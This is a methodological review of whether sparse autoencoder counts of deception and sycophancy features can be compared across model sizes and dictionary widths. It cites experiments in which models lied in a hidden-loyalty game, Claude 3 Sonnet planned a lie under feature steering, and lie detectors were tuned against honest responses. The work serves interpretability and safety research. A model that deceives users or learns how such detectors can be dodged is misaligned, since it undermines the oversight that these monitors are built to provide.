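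Even if the extra structure consists of concepts, reconstruction error doesn't show which ones. Suppose the largest model had 1,000 concepts about deceit that the smallest lacked, and each occurred on one token in a million, where it accounted for a tenth of the activation's squared length. Leaving out all 1,000 would raise the average error by 0.0001, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. That increase would be too small to see on a chart of reconstruction error. The extra features that a larger model needs could just as well all concern chemistry, computer code or Finnish grammar.

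Gao and colleagues similarly say of their own work that the purpose of an autoencoder is to find useful features. They devised other tests, including one that looks for the single feature that best predicts the answer in each of 61 classification tasks. But they compared model sizes using reconstruction error alone.

### What the GPT-4 autoencoder leaves out

The largest autoencoder in that study had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4 it captured by replacing the real activations with its reconstructions and running the rest of the model to get its predictions.

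The customary score compares the damage from using an autoencoder's reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The GPT-4 autoencoder did extremely well on it, avoiding 98.2 per cent of the damage. But setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much training compute would produce a model that predicts text equally well. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

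When GPT-4 runs on activations reconstructed from 16 million autoencoder features, it predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The reconstruction errors could be spread evenly over everything GPT-4 does. More worryingly, they could mostly affect whatever distinguishes it from a smaller model, especially if that depends on rare or complicated concepts, which an autoencoder is most likely to miss. A list of GPT-4's features might then look much like a smaller model's, even if the two models differed a great deal.

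Two other limits apply to any search for value-related features in this dictionary. The autoencoder processed text in passages of 64 tokens, or about 50 English words, and Gao and colleagues say this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A lie that depends on what the user said a page earlier cannot occur in such a passage. They also report that many features, especially in GPT-4, still fire on a mixture of unrelated things if you sample their activations at random instead of taking the strongest. If labels are less reliable for larger models, equal numbers of "deception" labels in GPT-4 and a small model would not mean equal numbers of deception features.

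### One dictionary size for three sizes of Gemma

A more direct test of abstraction is whether a model's features respond to a sentence's meaning or to how it is written. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran such a test on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for each. Only 10 to 20 features were active on an average token.

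The test relies on a peculiarity of Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert one into the other letter by letter, so the script changes while every word stays the same. Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase of each. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected the faulty ones. For each text, Karne recorded the set of features active on the last token, and compared two sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either:

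$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The table gives the averages over all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The last column converts each average into the number of features two texts would share if each had 22 active features, the average at one of the middle layers.

| What differs between the two texts | Jaccard index | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 19 |
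| Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the alphabet had the least effect. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share only their meaning, but the proportion of features they had in common was still about three times that of unrelated sentences, so some features do follow meaning across languages. The index for such pairs reached 0.57 in the lower middle layers.

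The same pattern appeared in the two smaller models. Changing the script altered the features less than changing the language did, and pairs that shared only their meaning overlapped far more than unrelated pairs. So a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features can already find features that are abstract in this sense in a model with a billion parameters. This is evidence against the claim that such abstraction appears only in large models. It is weaker evidence against a gradual increase with model size, because Karne plots the results for the three sizes as curves over depth and doesn't give an average for each model.

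A dictionary this small is also poorly suited to finding differences between models. Given the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found, it should mostly contain concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens, which even a small model has had many chances to learn. If larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in the rarer concepts they represent, dictionaries of 16,384 features would make large and small models look alike.

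Karne repeated the analysis of the largest model with a dictionary 16 times as wide. The comparisons came out in the same order and varied with depth in nearly the same way, but all the overlaps were lower, which Karne attributes to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Comparing the small model with the narrow dictionary to the large model with the wide one might therefore have made the larger model look less abstract. Using a wider dictionary for the larger model inflates its feature count but can lower a measure of how much its features generalize.

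### The same label with a different reach

Karne also tested whether a feature's label still holds when the same content is written differently. The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automated label described a subject rather than a form of writing. For instance, a feature labeled "diseases and conditions" should fire on a sentence about infectious diseases in any language the model knows.

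At the deepest layer tested in the 27-billion-parameter model, these features failed to fire on 7.3 per cent of the English paraphrases, 25.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6 per cent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Since the words were identical, meaning can't explain the gap between the scripts. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data, and Serbian, particularly in Cyrillic, is rare on the web. In the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models, the features also failed least often on English and most often on Cyrillic, and the gap between the scripts grew with depth.

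Karne read 60 of the failures and found that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that its label didn't mention. The failure rates are therefore an unreliable measure of how often a feature misses its concept, but they are better evidence that a label leaves out part of what a feature does.

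A comparison of values across models would face the same problem. A small and a large model might each have a feature labelled "deception", and a count of labels would score them equally even if one fired on deceit in a dozen languages and the other mainly on English crime reports. Karne uses deception as a hypothetical example, but the study did not test any value concept. Its sentences were about subjects such as travel, science and politics.

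### Counts that rise with everything at once

When a study reports more features in larger models, we need to check what changed besides model size. *ScopeSAE* introduces a method that trains one autoencoder on activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that matters most to the model's prediction. An appendix applies the method to four models and reports 433 interpretable features in the smallest and 14,022 in the largest. The paper concludes that larger models contain more factors for the method to expose.

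| Model | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Interpretable features | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

Dictionary size cannot explain the whole increase. The largest dictionary is less than five times the size of the smallest, while the count rises 32-fold. But most of that rise comes from the smallest Qwen model. Between the two Llama models, the count rises by a factor of 2.6 while the dictionary and the number of active features both double, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 for everything else. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the new method raised the count by a factor of 1.8, from 2,916 to 5,319, with the same dictionary size.

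The counting rule may also have lowered the number of interpretable features found in the smallest model. A feature counts as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 and it is active in at least four contexts within 10 million tokens, whether or not those contexts have anything in common. *ScopeSAE* rescales each activation vector so that its squared length equals its number of entries, which is 896 for the smallest model and 4,096 for the largest. If the features' directions have length one, a feature with an activation of 15 has a squared length of 225, which is about 25 per cent of the vector's squared length in the smallest model and 5.5 per cent in the largest. *ScopeSAE* reports using the same evaluation metrics for all four models, so the threshold was presumably the same too.

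It is hard to say how much this lowered the smallest model's count. The largest model has four times as many active features per token, so each supplies a smaller share on average. The threshold is about eight times the average share in the smallest model and about seven times in the largest. Analysts should still set such a threshold relative to each model's activations before drawing conclusions from a comparison of counts.

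A different kind of problem affects the pass rates in *Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026). To find features that directly promote particular output tokens, Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. A feature that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" is the sort that passes.

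With dictionaries of about 16,000 features, 24.01 per cent of features passed all three criteria in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 features, 23.32 per cent passed. These similar rates don't show that model size and dictionary size make no difference, because Liu and Deng set the cutoffs separately for each model, at the median score of the features in the layer two-thirds of the way through it. At that layer, half the features pass each criterion by definition. If the three criteria were independent, an eighth would pass all of them, and if they always agreed, half would. An average of about a quarter is unsurprising in a model of any size, and these rates can't show whether the larger Gemma has more such features in absolute terms.

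Differences in design also matter more here than differences in size. When Liu and Deng applied a similar test to how features read input tokens, only 11.82 per cent of the same Llama features passed. The pass rate for output tokens rose from near zero in Llama's first layers to more than 60 per cent in its last, while in Gemma it was high at both ends and low in the middle. Liu and Deng attribute this difference to Gemma using the same matrix to read and produce tokens, while Llama uses separate ones. Comparing the two families at an early layer would therefore give a very different result from comparing them near the end. The test would also reveal little about values, since a feature for deceit that promotes no particular word would probably fail it in any model.

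### Measuring without a dictionary

A linear probe, like those that Karvonen and colleagues used to measure absorption, avoids the choice of dictionary size altogether. For deception, the analyst fits a direction $w$ and an offset $c$ to the activations $h$ of labelled passages, so that

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

is high for the deceptive passages and low for the honest ones. If the probe then classifies new passages correctly, the information was present in the activations in a simple form. Nothing in the procedure corresponds to the number of features.

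The model's size still affects the probe, because the direction $w$ has as many entries as the activation. With 5,000 passages labelled at random, a probe on activations of width 5,120 can almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, while a probe on activations of width 2,048 almost never can. The larger model would therefore seem to represent the concept better on the passages used to fit the probe, whatever it had learned. A fair comparison has to use new passages and control for what a probe can achieve without the concept.

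In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used probes in this way on Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. One task was to choose the verb after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" is correct even though the nearest noun is singular. They trained probes to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept prompts with the same noun together when splitting the data so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing nouns. They compared these probes with others trained on the words alone, on random numbers and on the untrained model.

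In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the probes could identify whether the subject was singular or plural before the models' own outputs favoured the right verb. Part of the reason was that the unembedding matrix was still changing. At one early checkpoint, the smaller model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues combined the same internal vector with the final unembedding matrix, "are" became more likely. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. Faster learning closed the gap between the probes and the outputs sooner and had little effect on the models' final quality.

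We therefore can't safely infer what a model represents from what it does. A small model that never behaves deceptively in a test may still carry the relevant information in its activations. The evidence for this is limited for finished models, though, because the gaps that He and colleagues studied occur early in training and concern one model at different times, not a small model and a large one. Telling whether a subject is singular or plural is also much simpler than telling whether somebody is lying.

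A probe trained to detect deception may instead detect words like "secretly", and it may pick up information that the model never uses. Probes also test only for concepts the analyst chose in advance, so they can show that two models both represent a known concept, but not that one of them makes distinctions within it that nobody has listed.

### Why a real effect is plausible

Larger models predict text better than smaller ones trained on the same data, so they must have learned something the smaller ones have not. Common patterns improve predictions the most, and a small model presumably devotes its limited capacity to those. A larger model should therefore add mostly rarer concepts and finer distinctions. For example, a small model might have a general concept of betrayal but no separate concept of someone who cooperates only until he is strong enough to stop, because such cases are rare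 and the general concept provides most of what the model needs to predict them.

Claude 3 Sonnet planned to lie to a user when researchers increased the activation of its secrecy feature. To plan a lie, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the user believes and what would reveal the lie. A model too weak to do this has less use for features that represent the parts of such a plan. If its dictionary lacked them, that would be an effect of the model's size and not of a dictionary with too few features.

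The argument from behaviour is weaker than it sounds, because a small model could fail at any one of these steps and still represent deceit. It might predict that a character in a novel is about to lie without being able to plan a lie itself. Features connected with harmful behaviour don't require a large model either. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, *ScopeSAE* identified some features that were more active on helpful responses and others that were more active on harmful ones. GPT-4o preferred the model's new answer to the original 62.5 per cent of the time when the helpful features were amplified, but only 35.7 per cent of the time when the harmful ones were. Suppressing the features had the opposite effects.

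The dictionary for that experiment had only 16,384 features. The other autoencoders in the comparison, most of them trained on a single layer, did not produce the same consistent pattern on the same model. If researchers find no features that steer a small model towards or away from harm, the autoencoder may therefore be the reason. But these features are probably broad, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model distinguishes flattery from manipulation, or withholding information from lying.

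If larger models do represent rarer concepts and finer distinctions, the effect of model size should depend on dictionary size. With a few thousand features, dictionaries for a small and a large model would both fill up with common concepts and would cover a similar share of a fixed list. With millions of features, the small model's dictionary might run out of new concepts and use its remaining features to split old ones, while the larger model's dictionary kept adding new concepts. The two dictionaries could have equally many alive features, and perhaps equally many with labels about deceit, but the larger model's would cover more rare concepts. None of the comparisons of model size described here examined this for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking or bias.

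Effects don't necessarily grow steadily with model size. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, the new scoring method had its largest advantage on the middle-sized of three models, so a study of only the smallest and largest would have missed the peak.

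## Deciding whether a feature counts as abstract and safety-relevant

Before counting value-related features in a small and a large model, an analyst needs a rule for which features to count. A label such as "deception" is not enough, because a feature may have that label because it fires on the word "lie", or on a few passages about deceit among thousands about something else. In a dictionary with millions of features, some will also fit a description by chance.

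### Checking the label against ordinary activations

Analysts usually label a feature from the passages where it fires most strongly, which are a small and unusual part of its activity. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's weaker activations, for example, are often on unrelated text. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the label fits less than 10 per cent of the feature's activations.

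That estimate relies on scores from Claude 3 Opus, which used a rubric that Templeton and colleagues had written:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token where the feature fires |
| 2 | Loosely related to that token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the text on which it fires |

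Templeton and colleagues applied the rubric to four features chosen for being easy to interpret, and specificity still fell as the activations weakened. They suggest that a weak activation may reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or that the feature may respond weakly to related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They also suggest that the autoencoder may have failed to separate two concepts, or that the label may be slightly wrong. Analysts should therefore score activations from the whole range, because scoring only the strongest ones mostly repeats the evidence used to choose the label.

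How to average the scores depends on their purpose. Suppose a deception feature fires 50 times at a strength of 10 on deceptive text and 950 times at a strength of 0.5 on unrelated text. Only 5 per cent of its activations fit the label, but they make up 51 per cent of its total activation strength. The first figure matters for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature fires. The second better reflects the feature's effect on the model, since stronger activations generally have more influence.

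The rubric measures precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit its label, but not recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. An analyst can raise precision by ignoring weak activations, but this lowers recall if some of those activations are real cases of the concept. Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation each time. This result is encouraging, but an encyclopedia's definition of a landmark is a very easy test, and there is no equivalent sentence for testing a deception feature.

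*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between catching lies and wrongly flagging honest responses. Its detector is a classifier trained on 1,598 features whose descriptions matched keywords such as "lie" and "deceit". It caught most lies while flagging as few as 0.1 per cent of honest responses, but catching more than 99 per cent of lies meant flagging over 10 per cent of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 responses were lies, a detector set to catch 99 of them would also wrongly flag about 990 honest responses.

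A keyword search of feature labels can return irrelevant features and miss relevant ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes a search for "sycophantic" in Neuronpedia, a public database of features and labels, that kept the 50 best matches for each of three models. This may be adequate for tracking sycophancy within a conversation, but it can't be used to decide which model has more sycophancy features, because the search keeps the same number for each model.

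### Following the idea instead of the word

An abstract feature should fire when unfamiliar words express its idea, but not when familiar words appear without it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet meets both conditions in an unusually clean test. It fires on the name of a function that adds numbers, but not when the same name belongs to a function that multiplies them. It also fires on a function that does no arithmetic itself but calls one that adds.

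Similar pairs of texts could test a deception feature. One possible set is:

| Text | Should it fire? | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A seller hides a car's faulty brakes, and nobody mentions lying | Yes | It follows certain words |
| An essay on whether white lies are wrong | Yes | It follows instances but not discussion |
| The seller's story in Finnish, or reworded | Yes | It depends on language or wording |
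| A picture of someone swapping price tags | Yes | It is limited to text |
| The seller's story, except that he doesn't know about the brakes | No | It follows false statements or faulty cars |
| "Lie down on the sofa" | No | It follows the word "lie" |

The fifth text may be the most useful because it keeps nearly all the words and changes only whether anyone intends to deceive. The picture should count in a comparison only if both models can process images. In the Gemma 3 study, even features with clear subject labels missed many Serbian sentences, so failing in one language doesn't necessarily mean that a feature only detects words.

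A cheaper first filter measures how many different tokens a feature fires on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the passages where a feature fires most strongly and calculated the share $q_t$ of its activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. They then computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

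A feature that fires only on "lie" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features.

But high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise, and its features had high entropy throughout. Low entropy doesn't rule out abstraction either, because a feature that represents the meaning of a whole sentence at its full stop would fire on only one kind of token. The measure is best used to find suspicious cases to read.

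Small changes of wording deserve a test of their own. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active after they had added adjectives. If $S_0$ is the set of features active on the plain noun and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

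A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should stay active when the adjective is added. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences that add up to five adjectives to a noun, and found that the active features changed by a substantially different amount than people would say the concept had. Their main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, with a dictionary of about 16,000 features. TopK autoencoders can't pass the test perfectly, since a new feature can become active only if another drops out. The study doesn't cover deception, but it is a good reason to test "a lie", "a clumsy lie" and "an elaborate lie" separately. If a feature stops responding when an adjective is added, a narrower feature may have absorbed it, in which case the narrower feature still represents the concept.

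### Testing features while a model lies or flatters

A feature could pass all of these tests and still be weak evidence about the model's own conduct, because recognizing deceit in a story is different from deceiving a user. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game of hidden loyalties. Each model received an invented transcript in which it secretly led one faction and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

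DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at labelled features from Gemma Scope, Google's public dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related features, and it kept lying whether they turned the features down or up, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

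The simplest explanation is that the labels describe text about deception, while a model that falsely claims to belong to the other side produces a short, ordinary sentence that doesn't mention deceit. Alternatively, the Llama dictionaries that DeLeeuw and colleagues analysed, with about 65,000 features each, may have been too small to include a feature for strategic lying. Playing a part in a game may also differ internally from deceiving someone in earnest. The team calls its findings preliminary and ran between 2 and 30 trials per model.

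The same study had more success without using feature labels. It took 149 prompts about insider trading and compared feature activations between those where a Llama model made the illegal trade and those where it refused. The two groups separated visibly when the team plotted the activations of all the features together. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These labels describe trading, not dishonesty, so the separation may reflect what the texts were about.

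Combining many features seems to work better than relying on one with a suitable label, as the detector built on 1,598 features also suggests. But a trained classifier can find useful combinations in almost any large set, so a comparison with 1,598 randomly chosen features would show whether the deception labels contributed anything. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on raw activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B. The features brought no clear overall improvement, although they helped some classifiers in a setting with pressure to cause harm. The autoencoder apparently preserved the information about deception but didn't make it easier to find.

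An analyst can also start from the behaviour and look for features that track it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write a neutral answer to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. Another model's sycophancy ratings closely matched the intended order (rank correlation 0.887). They searched a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B and kept those whose average activation never fell as the answers went from neutral to more sycophantic, or from neutral to less sycophantic. They report that these features detected sycophancy as well as or better than a language model judge, and that steering with them made the model less sycophantic.

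A search of the labels would have missed several of these features. Bohacek and colleagues rated "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages" an adequate label for a sycophancy feature, and "characters performing formal or submissive actions in roleplay" a partially adequate one. One inadequate label was "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities". They wrote new labels based on their own data. An analyst comparing two models would have to relabel both dictionaries this way, since relabeling only one would raise its count.

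Some features could pass the ordering test by luck. Four averages that vary at random have a 1 in 24 chance of being in increasing order, so about 417 out of 10,000 such features would pass. The detection and steering results make it unlikely that most of the selected features passed by luck, but they don't rule out that some did.

### Intervening on the feature

Steering can test whether a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed this test in both directions. When Templeton and colleagues raised it, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they set it far below zero, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Raising the sycophancy and secrecy features also had the expected effects in individual transcripts.

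Any strong intervention may change a model's behaviour, so the effect of intervening on particular features should be compared with the effect of intervening on others. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed groups of features from Gemma 2 2B during several tasks, such as inferring a rule about arbitrary words from examples. In one case, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When they instead removed nine other features that were about as active, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent across 20 different sets, so the original nine mattered to the task.

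Hoang and colleagues removed individual features in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features, even among those that mattered, pushed the scores in a consistent direction. A feature's label can also fail to describe its effect, as with the sarcasm features that controlled malicious answers in GPT-4o. The features that detect deception may not be the same ones that influence it, so an analyst should decide beforehand which to count.

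Feature counts from different autoencoders aren't necessarily comparable, even when a causal test is used to select the features. Hoang and colleagues used one procedure to select the features that control which country Gemma 2 2B associates with a city. It selected 12,900 features from a ReLU autoencoder, 2,828 from a TopK autoencoder and 3,654 from a Matryoshka autoencoder, although all three had about 65,000 features and were trained on the same layer of the model.

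A very selective feature can also have little influence on a model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 Small on sentences where two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model must name the recipient. Fifteen features each responded strongly to one name, but removing all fifteen left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts. Features that distinguished the names more sharply tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). After a change of wording, many features still fired as before but influenced the answer much less. The study covers one small model and one simple task, so the negative correlation may not hold elsewhere.

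Removal may have so little effect partly because models represent the same thing more than once. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports an example involving sycophancy, using directions from principal component analysis, a statistical method, instead of a sparse autoencoder. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the behavioural shift for one type of sycophancy and 86 per cent for another. Removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7 per cent. A feature that fails a removal test may therefore still carry information about sycophancy. If a larger model has more redundancy, a rule that requires every feature to be necessary would undercount its features.

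### False hits grow with the dictionary

Suppose that a search of labels wrongly accepts one feature in 100,000 as a deception feature. This is an invented rate, and a very low one. The expected number of false hits is the rate multiplied by the number of alive features:

| Alive features | Expected false hits | Total if 20 features are real |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.16 | 20 |
| 1.03 million | 10 | 30 |
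| 11.7 million | 117 | 137 |

The last two rows use the numbers of alive features in Anthropic's smallest and largest dictionaries. If all three dictionaries contained the same 20 genuine features, the number of hits would still rise almost sevenfold, and only 15 per cent of the hits in the largest dictionary would be genuine. The actual increase in hits could be steeper, since automated labels become less reliable as dictionaries grow.

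With an error rate this low, an analyst checking features at random would have to check hundreds of thousands to see a few mistakes. Reading all 137 hits and discarding the bad ones is much easier, but it works only if the analyst samples weak activations as well as strong ones. The analyst also can't tell from reading whether a convincing feature reflects something the model learned. That requires comparison with a baseline that has learned less.

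### Untrained models and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and tested how well the labels predicted where the features fired. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. A noise control scored close to chance.

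The scores rose with model size in the random versions too, so a rising average label score is poor evidence that larger models have learned clearer concepts. Heap and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries caused the rise, because each had an expansion factor of 64 and so grew with the model. In a larger dictionary, each feature accounts for less and can be more specific.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They made three baselines for Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each:

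- In the frozen decoder, the directions that rebuild the activation stay at random values.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a feature fires stay at random values, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

With the soft-frozen decoder, labels predicted where features fired with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. In a test that classifies texts with a single feature, the frozen decoder and the ordinary autoencoder both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate such results, because among tens of thousands of features some will match a concept by chance.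 One feature from their baselines was labelled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", and someone searching for value-related features would readily accept it.

One reply to these results, from Heap and colleagues, is that ordinary text already has sparse structure, since most concepts appear only rarely, and a random network may preserve it. An autoencoder that finds simple features in such a network could be describing it accurately. The features from random models were also simpler. Their entropy tended to be low and did not rise with depth as it did in trained models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

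The random dictionaries all processed the activations of a trained model, which presumably places similar texts close together, so even a random direction with a high threshold may pick out a group of related passages. Training could also change the soft-frozen directions a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

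The more severely restricted baselines did worse on some tests. In one comparison, the ordinary autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79 per cent, and the other two about 60. In a test of editing facts, such as changing a city's country but not its language, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the ordinary autoencoder 0.72 to 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

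These replies are a good defence of individual features that have passed tests of abstraction and causal influence, but they don't justify comparisons based on labels or average scores. Researchers who count deception labels also need the count from a random baseline with the same dictionary size, because only the excess is evidence of something the model has learned.

### Repeat runs and false-discovery control

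Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start is another way to find directions that fit a concept by luck, since these are unlikely to recur. But genuine features may not recur either. In the studies already described, the overlap between runs varied widely, and rare features tended to be the least stable.

Requiring a feature to appear in every training run would remove many of the features that a study of values is meant to find. If a real but rare feature appears in half of all runs, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one of three runs will contain it, but only a 12.5 per cent chance that all three will. Reporting how many runs contain a feature for each concept is more informative than discarding features that don't recur. Recurrence also doesn't rule out labelling errors, because a feature for golf could be labelled as being about lies in every run.

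Statistics offers a more formal way to limit false hits. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs to features that might indicate whether a film review is positive. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the reviews. A classifier then receives both. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and the copy the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is

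$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are accidents. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10 per cent, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

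Enkhbayar tested 512 features from a dictionary for Pythia 70M, and 129 passed. About 13 of these could be expected to be false positives. A feature can fail because another one carries the same information, or because 4,096 sentences were too few to detect its contribution, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee behind the figure of 13 also depends on approximating the features' activations with a bell-shaped distribution, although sparse features are zero most of the time.

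Passing such a test shows that a feature is statistically linked to the labelled texts, so a feature for the word "wonderful" could correctly pass without being abstract. The method needs more texts than features, so the test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. Filtering a large model's dictionary by activity in a similar way would probably remove a feature for treacherous turns before the test began.

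## Designing a comparison that separates the two sizes

Separating the effects of model size and dictionary size requires a crossed design, in which researchers train a dictionary of every width on every model. A wide dictionary on a small model is the most informative combination, but it is also the one researchers have the least reason to train.

### The procedure

1. Write a list of concepts, with a definition and test passages for each, before looking at any features. Estimate how often each concept occurs in the text for training the autoencoders.
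2. Choose at least three sizes of model from one family and at least three dictionary widths, and train an autoencoder for every combination on the same text.
3. Repeat the training of each combination from at least three random starting points.
4. Run the same search in every dictionary, and take the same number of candidate features for each concept.
5. Have one language model label all the candidates in random order, without information about which model or dictionary each came from.
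6. Apply a rule fixed in advance to decide whether any candidate represents the concept, and report the share of concepts covered in each combination.

The concept list should not come from published features, because most of those come from large models with wide dictionaries and would bias the new study towards that combination. The list should also include ordinary concepts, such as kinds of cheese, that are about as common as the safety-related ones. If the large model gains as many features for the ordinary concepts as for the safety-related ones, the finding is about rare concepts in general, not safety in particular.

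*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used a test that would suit the last step. The test had eight matched pairs of texts for each of 13 families of concepts. A feature passed only if it responded more strongly to the text with the concept than to its match, and if its strongest activations on other text independently confirmed the concept. Most candidates failed, some because they responded to a topic that often accompanies the concept. *SharedSAE* looked for features that four models share, so it required a response in all four. A comparison of sizes should test each model separately, because a joint requirement would discard anything that only the large model represents.

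Blind labelling prevents an analyst from favouring the model they expect to do better. The labelling model should preferably not be one of the subject models.

Coverage is a safer measure than a raw count because many other factors affect the count. When Bereska and colleagues examined one layer of a 70-million-parameter model, about 21,000 features fired, but the effective number, which gives little weight to rarely active features, was 5,600. They advise comparing such numbers only between networks analysed with identical settings.

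Repeat runs show how much coverage varies when only the random initialization changes, and a difference between models has to exceed that variation. The comparison should also include dictionaries trained on a version of each model with random weights, the control that Heap and colleagues used. Scoring these dictionaries in the same way shows how many concepts a dictionary of each width appears to cover by accident.

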